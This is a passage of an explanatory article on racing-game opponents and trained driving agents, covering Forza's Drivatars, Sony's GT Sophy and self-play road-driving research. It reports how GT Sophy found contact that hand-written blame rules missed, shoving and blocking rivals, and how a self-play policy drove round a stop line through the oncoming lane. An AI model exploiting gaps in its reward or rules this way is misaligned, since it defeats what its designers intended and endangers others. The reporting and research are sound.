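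All of these problems combine at the start of a race, when the full field heads for one line through the first corner. In *Forza Motorsport* (2023), opponents bunched up around Turn 1 while the first few built a lead that players couldn't close, according to a developer statement reproduced by TechPowerUp. For the online simulator iRacing, OverTake advises setting several of the computer drivers' attributes to between 45% and 55% to avoid major pile-ups.

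One developer's account fits this explanation. The head of AI at the studio behind *Project Motor Racing* said on the studio's site, Straight4, that current driving programs are quite good on an empty, dry track but struggle in situations such as overtaking and running two or three abreast.

There is much less evidence about the older Gran Turismo games. In *What makes good AI?*, a thread on the fan forum GTPlanet, one player complains that the opponents follow their racing line as if nobody else were on the track, and another replies that they clearly do overtake. To test whether the game calculates the cars' paths in advance, a participant suggests restarting a race, staying behind the other cars and watching whether they make identical moves. Identical moves would not prove this, because a program that reacts to traffic will also repeat itself if it starts from the same position and nothing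 disturbs it.

### Forza without the cheats

The Forza series has tried several remedies. For years its opponents, called Drivatars, copied real players. Dan Greenawalt, then game director of *Forza Motorsport 5*, explained in an interview carried by Operation Sports that the system didn't need to understand a habit to learn it. If 300,000 out of a million people braked suddenly in front of a following car, the Drivatars could learn that people do this. Wccftech reports that they also reproduced the behaviour of unsafe drivers. The studio had to add limits, such as preventing Drivatars from deliberately hitting strangers.

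For the 2023 *Forza Motorsport*, developer Turn 10 stopped copying players. Esaki promised opponents as fast as the fastest humans "without any cheats, hacks, and rubber banding", and added that such tricks often cause collisions. A machine-learned controller works the throttle, brakes and steering, and follows a line that an optimiser refined by driving each track 26,000 times. For the previous game, a developer drew three lines per circuit by hand, according to TechRadar's *This AI improvement changes everything in Forza Motorsport*.

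The new Drivatars still followed a racing line, however. Greenawalt told the magazine *Edge*, in an article on Readly (2023), that the studio had used machine learning to train the car control before launch, but not to power the Drivatars' "moment-to-moment decisions". The training made the cars quick, but a better line for driving alone does not determine how a car should respond when another car is on that line.

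Turn 10 Studios acknowledged in *Changes to Drivatar AI Coming in Forza Motorsport Update 20* (April 2025) that Drivatars in traffic often had to leave their optimised line and find another, which led to collisions and cars running off the track. The studio had already stopped them from following their lines too strictly, and it wanted to reduce "awkward mergers" as cars returned to the ideal line. The update trained them on several lines so that they could drive fast on each and blend from one to another.

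This is good evidence for the line-following explanation, since a studio has little reason to exaggerate its own game's faults. It also suggests that removing rubber-banding does not stop the crashes. It is less clear how much the update helped, because Turn 10 published no collision rates from before or after it.

Other current games have similar trouble. Harrison-Lord (2026) had seen few opponents as "dunderheaded" as those in the simulator *Rennsport* when it came out in late 2025, and found them still "pretty hopeless" before a September update, according to *Rensport update introduces sharper AI, lighting and force feedback alongside fresh DLC*. The developer said the update would make them more aware of rivals and track limits, and less hesitant. Opponents in the upcoming *Track Day: From Street to Circuit* change their line in traffic and return to the optimal one after a manoeuvre,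 according to McMahon (2026), in *Track Day*. Whether they return safely will depend on how well they check for a car already on that line.

*Forza Horizon 6*, an open-world game from Playground Games, drew complaints in 2026 about its opponents' pace and their contact with players. A reviewer in Neowin's *Forza Horizon 6 is getting fixes for bad AI drivers* called their behaviour unfair. The studio said in *Thank You for Playing Forza Horizon 6!* (2026) that it was looking into reports that opponents were sometimes too fast to compete with. A June patch adjusted the difficulty and fixed a problem with how opponents behaved at the start. In *Forza Horizon 6's latest patch may have quelled Bowie Knife99's rage*, whose title refers to a notorious Drivatar, PC Gamer hoped the patch would stop opponents ramming players side-on at the start line.

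### A close race or a fair one?

Developers disagree about whether a game should adjust its opponents. Mark argues that rubber-banding is sometimes a design requirement because a game's main selling point may not work without it. For example, a game about attacking nearby cars has to keep cars near the player. Tomlinson and Melder want players of varying ability to have a reasonable chance of winning, which opponents with fixed performance can't offer. A player who is 1% slower than the field loses 0.9 seconds on every 90-second lap and will soon be driving alone.

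Gilfeather also made the opposing argument, that players want to compete under the same rules as their opponents. This matters most in a simulator, where many people race to find out whether they are improving. In the earlier example with rubber-banding, a player who improved from 51 to 52 m/s would see the winning margin grow only from 40 metres to 80. Without rubber-banding, it would grow from 600 metres to 1,200, so the improvement would be easy to notice.

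iRacing has tried a compromise. It introduced computer opponents around the start of 2020, according to Online Race Driver's *Adaptive AI Opponents Arrive With iRacing 2025 Season 2* (2025), and at first players set the difficulty themselves. Since April 2025 they can instead choose a low, medium or high level of challenge, which the program fits to each person, as Hill (2025), in *2025 Season 2 NEW FEATURE // Adaptive AI*, explains. The release notes in Box This Lap's *iRacing* add that the opponents' skill changes during the event according to the player's lap times.

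Matching opponents to a player's lap times is different from matching them to the player's position. If a player loses 50 metres in a spin, a rule based on the gap slows the opponents at once. A rule based on typical lap times can leave their pace unchanged, so the player has to win the distance back. But if it gave one slow lap a lot of weight, it would behave more like rubber-banding. iRacing has not published its formula. Hill also warns that some of the fastest players may be too quick for the system.

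Developers can answer most of the objection to the adjustment by telling players about it and letting them turn it off. Players who choose an adaptive opponent have accepted the adjustment, but without that knowledge they may draw the wrong conclusion from a win. Hidden adjustment is easier to defend in an arcade game like *Pure*, where few people treat the result as a measure of skill.

### Trackmania's way out

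The Trackmania games avoid the problem because rivals' cars normally pass through each other. Players race side by side on the screen, but each is driving a separate time trial, so nobody can block, ram or force another car wide.

This has made the series popular with people who train driving programs. Linesight, a hobby project, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a higher reward. It rewards progress along the track and penalises time. Its agents have beaten human records on some tracks. The game suits this training because the same inputs from the same start produce the same run, so the agent can practise a corner thousands of times under identical conditions.

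Those records are real achievements in car control, but the agents never had to deal with traffic. Other cars didn't affect their reward, so nothing in training encouraged them to brake for another car, leave it room or defend against it. With collisions switched on, such an agent would probably drive straight into a rival in its path. GT Sophy, by contrast, trained with cars that it could hit.

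## How did a trained program learn to race people cleanly?

Sony AI, Sony's research company, built GT Sophy with Polyphony Digital, the studio behind the Gran Turismo games, and Sony Interactive Entertainment, the PlayStation company. In October 2021, four copies of the program beat four of the world's best *Gran Turismo Sport* players in races where the cars could block and hit each other. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how the program was trained.

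GT Sophy learned by reinforcement learning, like the Trackmania agents, without being given a racing line or a set of overtaking behaviours. At each step, the program receives a description of the situation, chooses an action and gets a numerical reward. Training adjusts the policy to earn more total reward, with later rewards counting for less. For GT Sophy, each tenth of a second of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9896, so a reward 6.6 seconds away counts half as much as an immediate one.

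### What the program receives and controls

GT Sophy gets its information directly from the game. It uses a map of the track to describe the road ahead as 60 points along each edge and 60 along the centre line. These cover about the next six seconds of driving, so at 200 km/h they are between 5 and 6 metres apart. The game also supplies the car's velocity, rotation and acceleration, the load on each tyre and the angle at which each tyre is slipping. Flags indicate when the car leaves the course, touches a wall or hits another car.

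Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes several attempts to represent the other cars to the program. The team first tried up to two dozen virtual rays that measured the distance to the nearest cars, but these had blind spots and did not show whether a car was speeding up or slowing down. The team also tried a grid of cells around the car that gave each rival's speed, but the network's output could jump when a rival crossed from one cell to the next. The final version uses two lists, one for cars ahead and one for cars behind, each sorted from nearest to farthest. Each entry gives a car's relative position, velocity and acceleration. The lists cover cars up to 60 metres ahead (75 at the fastest track) and 20 metres behind.

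GT Sophy returns two numbers ten times a second. One sets the steering, and the other sets the throttle when positive and the brakes when negative. Human players can also change gear and adjust the traction control, but GT Sophy cannot.

### How it learns

The learning algorithm, quantile regression soft actor-critic (QR-SAC), trains two kinds of neural network together: the actor, which is the policy, and the critic, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring. Training shifts the actor towards the actions with the highest estimates. "Soft" refers to a small bonus for varied actions, which encourages exploration.

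An ordinary critic predicts only the average outcome. Suppose a late-braking pass earns 10 points four times in five and costs 30 the rest of the time (invented figures). The average is 2, although no single attempt earns anything close to that. The QR-SAC critic instead predicts 32 quantiles, values spread across the range of outcomes from worst to best. For each quantile i, training moves the prediction towards

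y_i = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ⁶r₇ + γ⁷(Z_i − α log π)

Here r₁ to r₇ are the rewards from the next seven steps, γ is 0.9896, and Z_i is the critic's estimate for that quantile after those steps. The last term is the bonus for variety, where π is the probability density of the action chosen then and α is 0.01. The actor is still trained to maximize the average. There are two critics, and the target uses the one with the lower average, because critics' estimates tend to be too high.

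The game cannot run faster than real time, so the team ran many copies of it. For solo driving, ten PlayStation 4 consoles with 20 cars each produced 4,800 hours of driving a day. Training for traffic used 21 consoles for 7 to 12 days. Sony AI's *Training the World’s Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022) reports that the program could complete slow laps after an hour and matched the game's built-in opponents after eight hours. Within a day or two it was faster than 95% of the human players in the team's data. Gaining the last few tenths of a second took over a week more.

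### What earns a reward

The team trained GT Sophy separately for three combinations of car and track: a fast road car at Dragon Trail Seaside, a GT3 racing car at Lago Maggiore, and a car that can exceed 300 km/h at the Circuit de la Sarthe, the home of the Le Mans 24-hour race. The total reward is a weighted sum of up to eight terms, and the team tuned the weights by hand for each track.

| Term | How the program calculates it | Purpose |
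|---|---|---|
| Course progress | metres gained along the centre line; nothing while off the course | speed |
| Off-course penalty | time off the course × speed squared (× speed at Sarthe) | no cutting corners |
| Wall penalty | time touching a wall × speed squared | no leaning on walls |
| Tyre-slip penalty | amount of sliding, added over the four tyres (not at Sarthe) | easier learning of car control |
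| Passing bonus | metres gained on each nearby rival; negative if the rival gains | overtaking and defending |
| Any-collision penalty | fixed amount for touching another car, whoever is at fault | no contact |
| Rear-end penalty | squared difference in velocity when hitting a car ahead | no ramming from behind |
| Unsporting-collision penalty | fixed extra amount for contact that is probably the agent's fault (Sarthe only) | no reckless driving |

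The progress reward made GT Sophy fast but didn't teach it to race other cars. It learned to follow a quick opponent and collect its reward for progress without risking a crash. The passing bonus gave it a reason to overtake. If GT Sophy goes from 10 metres behind a rival to 5 metres ahead, it earns a bonus for 15 metres. It loses the same amount if the rival then reverses the move, which gives it a reason to defend and prevents it from collecting points by letting a car past and overtaking it again.

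The rear-end penalty rises steeply with the force of the hit, so the penalty for running into a car at a relative speed of 5 m/s is 25 times the penalty at 1 m/s. The unsporting-collision penalty applies when the agent hits a car from behind or from the side on a straight, or touches one in a bend, unless the other car ran into the back of it.

### Too timid or too aggressive

In its first tests against Polyphony's best drivers, the team used a single penalty for any collision. The agent sometimes braked or moved out of the way when an opponent was near, partly because it was penalized even when the opponent had caused the contact, so it learned to avoid anyone who might hit it. With a very large penalty, it pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove on alone.

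The team therefore wanted to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. The game records contact but not who was at fault, which human stewards decide in official races. Sony AI considered training a classifier, a program that would learn to identify the driver at fault from labelled examples, but had too few examples. The researchers instead wrote rules by hand, using the data they had and conversations with stewards. Under every version of the rules, the agent learned to make some kind of contact that they did not penalise. Just over a week before the first public event, it was shoving cars aside and blocking so aggressively that Polyphony's drivers said stewards would disqualify it.

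The solution was a small penalty for every contact and larger penalties for the worst kinds. Suppose, for illustration, that holding position beside a rival is worth 5 points and carries a 10% chance of contact, and that the agent is to blame for a tenth of those contacts. Shoving the rival aside is also worth 5 points and always causes contact, but of a kind the blame rule doesn't cover. If only blamed contacts were penalized, the agent would score better by shoving, but a penalty for every contact would apply to shoving ten times as often as to holding position.

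| Penalty | Average cost of holding position | Cost of shoving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for every contact | 10 | 100 | gives way |
| 100 only when the rule blames the agent | 1 | 0 | holds, and shoves |
| 20 for every contact, plus 80 when the rule blames the agent | 2.8 | 20 | holds, and does not shove |

The small general penalty closes the loophole, and because it is small, the agent can still afford to race close to others.

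The right size of penalty also depends on how well the agent drives. If better car control cuts the chance of contact in the example from 10% to 2%, holding position loses the agent only 2 points on average, even under the harshest rule. According to Sony AI, the final agent raced confidently despite a penalty that had made earlier versions timid because it could by then drive safely much closer to other cars and had practised against better opponents.

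### Practising what rarely happens

A program that trains alone learns nothing about other cars, and in ordinary races it learns some skills very slowly. One is the slingshot pass, in which a driver follows another car closely, gains speed from the lower air resistance in its wake (the slipstream), and pulls out to overtake. To practice this, the program needs a car the right distance ahead on a long straight, which may not happen even once in a race. If that car always keeps to the right, the program learns to pass only on the left.

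Wurman and colleagues called this the exposure problem and addressed it with mixed-scenario training. In the basic scenarios, the agent started with zero, one, two, three or seven opponents nearby, at random positions and speeds, and drove for 150 seconds. A retired Gran Turismo competitor helped choose the situations most likely to decide a race on each track. The team turned these into short exercises, such as crowded starts, difficult corners in traffic and slipstream passes. In the slipstream exercises, PID controllers like those described earlier kept some opponents on a chosen side of the track.

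The agent practised all the scenarios throughout training, because it could forget one skill while learning another. It learned from random batches of 1,024 stored experiences. If slipstream passes made up 1% of the store, a batch would contain about ten on average, and sometimes five or fewer. The team therefore kept each type of scenario in its own table and drew a fixed share of every batch from each table. At Sarthe, the team also saved the moments just before the agent lost control and used them as starting points for more practice.

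### Practising against the right opponents

Training GT Sophy only against copies of itself did not prepare it to race people. A human may brake for a corner a fraction of a second before GT Sophy would, and an agent that has raced only its own copies has not learned to allow for this. It then hits the car in front, as TUM's car did in Abu Dhabi, and gets the penalty. Wurman and colleagues point out that chess and Go do not have this problem, because a player's poor move cannot earn the opponent a penalty.

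The team instead used a mixture of earlier agents, chosen for good behaviour, and the game's slower built-in drivers. To test how much this mattered, it trained five agents from scratch against each of three groups of opponents, then had them race the October version of GT Sophy at Sarthe in teams of four:

- Agents trained only against the built-in drivers caused many collisions and scored moderately. They had seen too little variety to know how other kinds of drivers behave.
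- Agents trained against aggressive opponents were uncompetitive. They had learned that being near another car usually led to a crash, so they kept away.
- Agents trained against the mixture scored best and had the fewest questionable collisions.

The same reward function therefore produced both reckless and timid drivers, depending on which opponents they practised against. This is good evidence that penalties alone do not determine how cleanly a program races. However, the tests measured behaviour against another AI team on one track, and the count of questionable collisions was only a rough guide to what stewards would have penalised.

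### Which parts mattered

Wurman and colleagues ran further ablations, which remove or change one part of a system to see what it contributed. In solo driving at Lago Maggiore, the version without quantiles was not faster than the best human. Describing the track as a series of points worked better than the alternatives. Without the off-course penalty, the agent completed far fewer laps within the track limits and was also slower. At Sarthe, ignoring the limits made the car faster, but the game would have added 28 seconds in penalties.

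When the researchers removed parts of the collision penalties, agents in the team races became much more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged them far too unsporting. The passing bonus, the special scenarios and the separate tables of experience were all important to the results.

Human judgement also played a large part in the final selection. Even after an agent stopped improving overall, further training could make it slightly better at slipstreaming and slightly worse in a chicane. The team saved thousands of policies, filtered them by lap time and collisions, and tested the rest on individual racing skills. A committee chose the best few, which then raced each other and finally Polyphony's drivers. The races against people revealed faults that races against other programs had not. According to Sony AI's *How to Train Your Race Car* (2022), some agents moved aside when a human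 lunged towards them from a safe distance, a tactic no AI opponent had ever used.

### The defeat in July

The first public event, on 2 July 2021, began with time trials. Three leading players each had 30 minutes to beat GT Sophy's lap time on one track, and they could follow a transparent "ghost" of its car.

| Track | Player | Player's best lap | GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon Trail Seaside | Emily Jones | 107.964 s | 106.417 s |
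| Lago Maggiore | Valerio Gallo | 114.466 s | 114.249 s |
| Circuit de la Sarthe | Igor Fraga | 194.888 s | 193.080 s |

In the team event, four copies of GT Sophy raced four leading Japanese players over three races. First through eighth place earned 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the last race, at Sarthe, counted double. GT Sophy won the first two races and led 40 points to 38. At Sarthe, the humans finished first, second, fifth and seventh, and won the event 86 to 70.

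GT Sophy had qualified at Sarthe with a lap almost 1.5 seconds faster than the humans'. Its leading car was soon only about a second behind the two humans in front, so at full pace it should have caught them within a lap, but it took until the last one. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) traces the defeat to three faults:

1. **A spin.** Each car had one policy for driving alone and another for traffic. One car switched from the faster solo policy to the traffic policy in the middle of a corner. The traffic policy could not handle the car's speed and position there, and the car spun.
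2. **Slow driving behind distant cars.** The agent had seldom practised with a rival 30 to 75 metres ahead. It relied too much on an input that reported only whether any car was in range, and slowed down even when the rival was too far away to matter.
3. **Giving way.** On the last lap, one GT Sophy car overtook Tomoaki Yamanaka for second place. When Yamanaka attacked again, it braked and let him past. Its training opponents had been too slow to fight back, so it had little experience of being overtaken.

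Sony AI attributes the third fault mainly to gaps in training, although it resembles the timidity that an excessive collision penalty produces. The agent was also sometimes too rough. The GT Sophy team received two penalties and one warning for collisions in this event, compared with one penalty for the humans.

### The rematch in October

The team had 111 days before the rematch. It replaced the two policies with a single larger network, which was slower to train but could drive both alone and in traffic. It removed the misleading input and added practice at catching cars 30 to 70 metres ahead. It also trained stronger opponents that still drove well, and added tests to find policies that slowed down or braked without good reason.

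On 21 October, the same four players raced GT Sophy on the same tracks in the same cars:

| | GT Sophy, July | Humans, July | GT Sophy, October | Humans, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside and Maggiore | 40 | 38 | 54 | 24 |
| Sarthe (double points) | 30 | 48 | 50 | 28 |
| **Total** | **70** | **86** | **104** | **52** |

Copies of GT Sophy finished first and second in all three races. At Sarthe, the copy that started in front collided with a human driver in the first chicane and fell to last place, but recovered to win. It took the lead by slipstreaming past Yamanaka, almost exactly where he had overtaken GT Sophy in July.

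GT Sophy's cars qualified first, third, fifth and seventh in October. If every car had finished where it started, GT Sophy would have won by 88 points to 68. Grid positions therefore account for 20 points of the 52-point margin, and gains during the races account for the other 32. Three races are a small sample, but the improvement was large and came against the same people on the same tracks.

The event is weaker evidence that GT Sophy raced more cleanly than its opponents. At Sarthe, stewards gave GT Sophy two penalties for excessive contact, and the humans one penalty and two warnings. The start there was so difficult that the team used a special policy for the first 2,100 metres, then switched to a slightly more competitive one. Eight copies of GT Sophy could get through the first chicane fairly smoothly, but with humans in the field there was always some bumping. GT Sophy had learned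 to keep contact within limits that stewards would accept, but not to avoid it entirely.

Wurman and colleagues also found the program's strategy weak. It passed at the first opportunity on a straight, even when this left the rival enough road to use the slipstream and pass back. It also fought to overtake cars that were about to slow down for a penalty, whereas a human might have waited for an easy pass.

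### What the result depends on

The game gave GT Sophy the exact positions, speeds and accelerations of the other cars, whereas the driverless cars at Yas Marina and Las Vegas have to detect other cars with cameras or laser scanners. GT Sophy could also track the cars behind it as precisely as those in front, while a human player has to use mirrors or look back. In one respect it had less information, because it received each car as a single point, without the direction the car was facing.

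The agent's computing delay was only 23 to 30 milliseconds, while a professional athlete typically takes 200 to 250 milliseconds to react. The team retrained the agent with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds, and it still beat the best human lap. But it drove those tests alone at Lago Maggiore, so nothing unexpected happened. A delay of 200 milliseconds can matter much more in traffic, where the car ahead may brake unexpectedly. How much of the agent's racing skill depends on quick reactions remains untested.

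Each 2021 agent was also trained for only one car on one track. The training method worked elsewhere, at least for solo driving. On the 20.8 km Nürburgring Nordschleife, a newly trained agent lapped in 5:22.975, almost four seconds faster than the best human time. But for racing, the reward weights, practice scenarios and opponents all took a lot of manual work, and the reward function never fully defined fair driving. Sony needed stewards and test drivers to decide when the behaviour was good enough. In Sony Interactive Entertainment's *Gran Turismo Sophy*, project lead Peter Wurman says the team underestimated how hard sportsmanship would be to get right.

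### From champion to everyday opponent

Sony then turned the agent into an opponent for ordinary players of *Gran Turismo 7*. The first release, in February 2023, offered four combinations of car and track and was available only until the end of March, according to Sony AI's *From Research to Deployment in One Year* (2023). Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) describes the later versions:

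| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | November 2023 | permanent feature, with more than 340 cars on nine tracks |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | players can set up their own races, with 19 tracks to choose from |
| 3.0 | December 2025 | part of a paid add-on with full race weekends |

To handle hundreds of cars, the agent needs information about which one it is driving. The drivetrain, which determines which wheels the engine turns, was one of the most useful facts to include, while weight did not capture a car's behaviour well. The agent also performed better when the network processed these fixed facts separately from the changing state of the race. Handling many cars removed one limit of the 2021 agents, which each drove only one.

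The aim had also changed by version 2.1, which Wurman says was meant to give beginners as well as experts an achievable and enjoyable race, so an opponent that always wins would be a failure. Sony AI says it trained for better sportsmanship too, but gives no collision or penalty rates for the commercial versions. The 2021 results therefore cannot show how cleanly today's opponents race. TecStudio's *Gran Turismo 7 recebe sete carros e Autumn Ring* (2026) reports that another update, due on 10 December 2026, will include changes to GT Sophy 3.0.

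Newer research has reduced the agent's dependence on data from the game. Sony AI describes a 2025 agent by Lee, Seno and colleagues that drives using camera images and motion sensors on its own car. During training, the critic still receives exact information about every car, but the actor never does, so the finished policy can drive without it. The network has a memory, which helps it work out where rivals are when it can see only part of the scene. On three tracks, the agent consistently beat 19 opponents, even when it started last. It outperformed the original GT Sophy on a narrow Tokyo course because the images show which way other cars are pointing. The images still come from a game, without the dust and blur that trouble real driverless cars. Finishing first also does not show that a steward would have approved of every pass.

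Two other projects address the work of tuning behaviour by hand. Ma and colleagues use a language model to write the reward function from an instruction to drive fast, stay on the track and avoid collisions, for example. The resulting agents are competitive with GT Sophy. But an instruction to avoid collisions does not define who is to blame for one, which Sony's researchers could not write down either. Wang and colleagues leave the trained policy unchanged and add a planner that adjusts its actions during the race, for example to make it drive more conservatively. This takes as few as 100 laps of data, compared with 80,000 for retraining with an older method. If the planner also works in traffic, a team could use it to correct an agent that stewards found too aggressive, instead of training a new one.

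## Can a car trained against copies of itself share the road with strangers?

Sony mixed older agents and slower drivers into GT Sophy's training because an agent that had raced only its own copies ran into people who braked earlier. Several research groups working on road driving have since trained cars entirely by self-play, in which a program practises against current or earlier copies of itself. Self-play needs no recordings of human drivers and no hand-scripted traffic, but the copies adapt to each other, and the training does not test how well they drive with anyone else.

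### A target that moves

Self-play repeats four steps:

1. Put the same policy, at first a random one, in every car in a simulated world.
2. Let the cars drive, and reward each for its own results, such as reaching its destination without a collision.
3. Adjust the policy so that actions which earned more reward than expected become more likely.
4. Put the new policy in every car and start again.

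In ordinary reinforcement learning, the surroundings follow the same rules throughout training, but in self-play they include the other cars, which change every round. Suppose a late dive to the inside of a corner works 80% of the time because nobody defends against it (the figures are invented). The policy learns to dive more often, so every car meets more dives and learns to close the gap. The dive now works perhaps 20% of the time, and what the policy learned about it is out of date. If the cars then stop diving, they may also stop defending, and the cycle can start again. Keeping some earlier copies of the policy in the traffic makes this cycle less likely.

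The changing opponents are also the main appeal of self-play. *TerraZero* (2026), which describes a driving simulator built for self-play, calls the effect an automatic curriculum. As the policy improves, the traffic around it improves too, so the practice gets harder without anyone designing harder exercises.

### The private convention

Suppose two companies, A and B, each train cars to pass each other head-on on an unmarked track. A car can keep to its own left or its own right. Two cars pass safely if they make the same choice and collide if they don't, because one car's left is the other's right.

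If a share q of the cars in training keep left, a car that keeps left passes safely in a share q of its meetings, and a car that keeps right in 1 − q. At q = 0.52, keeping left is slightly better, so training makes it more common, which makes it better still. Eventually every car keeps left. A small majority that arose by chance has settled the convention, and another training run could as easily settle on the right. Suppose A's cars end up keeping left and B's keep right:

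| Safe passes | Meeting one of A's cars | Meeting one of B's cars |
|---|---|---|
| **A's car** | 100% | 0% |
| **B's car** | 0% | 100% |

Both companies have a perfect record in their own tests. The fault appears only in cross-play, which pairs programs from different people or separate training runs. If A owns 90% of the cars on the track, B's cars crash in 90% of their meetings and A's in 10%, though neither program is better. Real driving involves many such choices. With just three independent choices, each equally likely to go either way, two training runs would agree on all three only one time in eight.

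Zero-shot coordination means working with an unfamiliar partner at the first meeting. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives cars from different firms as an example and illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players each choose a lever without communicating and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Programs trained by self-play agree on one of the nine and score 1. Two programs trained separately will usually have picked different levers, so they average about 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the better choice with a stranger because it is the only one that stands out.

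The same failure occurs in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and rely on each other's hints. Programs trained by self-play scored 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners, but only 2.52 on average with separately trained partners. They had developed private codes. In one pairing, a hint about a certain colour meant "discard your first card" to the program giving it and "play your second card" to its partner.

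Other-play, the remedy that Hu and colleagues propose, takes away the arbitrary part of the code during training. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest joint score J(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximises

E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged, such as swapping the colours of the cards, and E_φ is the average over all such relabellings. In the passing example, φ would swap left and right for one of the cars in half the meetings. Keeping left would then fail half the time, and the policy would have to find something that the swap doesn't affect, such as having the slower car wait at a wide spot. That takes longer, but like the 0.9 lever it works with more partners.

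In Hanabi, other-play raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the programs also learned to predict which of their cards were playable. Twenty members of a board game club also scored higher with an other-play program, averaging 15.75 points compared with 9.15 with a self-play one.

If "the slower car waits" and "the faster car waits" work equally well, two companies using other-play could still choose different rules. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein et al., 2021) shows that other-play does not break such ties consistently and needs an extra tie-breaking rule, which everyone would have to share. Coordination is easier in traffic than in Hanabi because roads have signs and markings and drivers can watch each other approach, but these cues help a car trained by self-play only if it learns to use them.

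### Apple's 1.6 billion kilometres

The largest published test of self-play for road driving comes from Apple. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving. The run took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. They estimate that training cost under $5 per million kilometres, which puts the total below $8,000.

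Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users on variants of eight artificial maps. One neural network drove all of them, including the trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. The team used several methods to keep the copies from behaving alike:

- **Rewards.** Each agent had its own random weights for collisions, comfort, red lights, staying in lane and several other things. Some drove cautiously, some ran red lights and a few drove against the traffic. An agent knew its own weights but not anyone else's.
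- **Bodies.** Lengths ranged from 0.8 to 7 metres, and acceleration and steering also varied.
- **Bad drivers.** Up to 5% of agents sometimes failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply at random moments. The policy did not learn from these agents' own driving, only from having to cope with them.
- **Traffic lights.** Their timing varied at random, and in a fifth of the episodes all of them were off.

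Most driving is uneventful and teaches the policy little, so the team discarded about 80% of the experience and kept the moments when an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected. Some skills still took very long to learn. When an obstruction forced several lanes into one, cars in the far lane could not merge reliably after 3 million kilometres of training, but every car could after 90 million.

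The team then tested the policy on three outside benchmarks without any further training. Scores are out of 100.

| Benchmark | Apple's policy | Best earlier result | Other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, test routes | 93 | 90 | rule-based, with staged hazards |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 94 | rule-based, with staged hazards |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 | rule-based, with staged hazards |
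| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 | rule-based, following lane centres |
| Waymax | 99.2 | at most 94.3 | rule-based, on paths that people drove |

This is evidence against the trap, because the policy had never met these other cars in training. But they were not human drivers. In nuPlan and Waymax, a simple formula set each car's speed from the gap in front of it, which made the cars easy to predict. Recordings of real traffic supplied their starting positions and, in Waymax, their paths. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. The researchers blamed five on the policy and nearly all the rest on erratic benchmark cars or scenarios that began with two road users already touching. These are their own judgements, though they published videos of the incidents.

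In the best-known result, simulated cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for American drivers. The simulated figure is stricter in that it counts any collision or departure from the road. However, every other car in that test was also a copy of the policy with its weights set for cautious driving. The team also turned off the random disturbances, let the cars make decisions more often, and made vehicles appear 10 centimetres larger on each side. The distance and time imply an average speed of about 20 km/h. The figure therefore shows how safely cautious copies drive around each other in slow city traffic, which corresponds to the 100% cells in the table for companies A and B.

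Apple tested the method only in a simulator, and the researchers say nobody can judge how well it works in the physical world until someone transfers it there. The policy also received the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly, and *Pictura* (2026) points out that hardly any sensors on a car could supply such information. *Pictura* and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) train on simplified camera views instead, but still in simulation. At least one company, the self-driving truck developer PlusAI, uses the method commercially and describes its training process in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

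### Attempts to repeat the result

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), at the University of Tartu in Estonia, followed Apple's approach with the aim of driving a real car in Tartu. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, they trained two policies on a detailed map of the city, again with random reward weights. The policy that was better at completing routes scored 29, 17 and 23 on the three CARLA tests where Apple's had scored 93, 99 and 92.

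This was not an exact replication, as the networks had a tenth as many parameters as Apple's and the better policy had 57 years of experience instead of 9,500. Much of the gap also came from differences in the rules. Of the 110 red-light violations that the group reviewed, about 84% happened because CARLA penalises a car that is still entering the junction when the light changes, which the training had allowed. In the other 16%, the policy drove round the stop line through the oncoming lane, which was possible in training because the simulated line covered only the car's own lane.

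A test at junctions shows the private convention most clearly. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line, timed so that they would collide if neither slowed down. The same policy drove both cars, and they never collided. But in 59% of the encounters, the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. When the researchers hid the give-way line from the policy, the outcome changed in only one of the 63. The copies reliably settled which car went first, but apparently without using the line.

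A human on the main road would expect the other car to wait. The researchers did not run this test with human drivers, so they can't say how many encounters would have ended in a crash. In CARLA, the policy did meet cars that would not cooperate. It sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching. Both cars braked, and then neither did anything to end the standoff. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on the cooperation of others.

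Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, measured the problem more systematically by placing the same planners in different kinds of traffic. These are some of their average scores, out of 100, on 1,000 difficult scenarios:

| Traffic | Self-play planner | Simple rule-based planner | Planner trained to imitate people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play cars | 59 | 21 | 34 |
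| Rule-based cars | 45 | 15 | 28 |
| Replayed human drivers | 37 | 12 | 38 |

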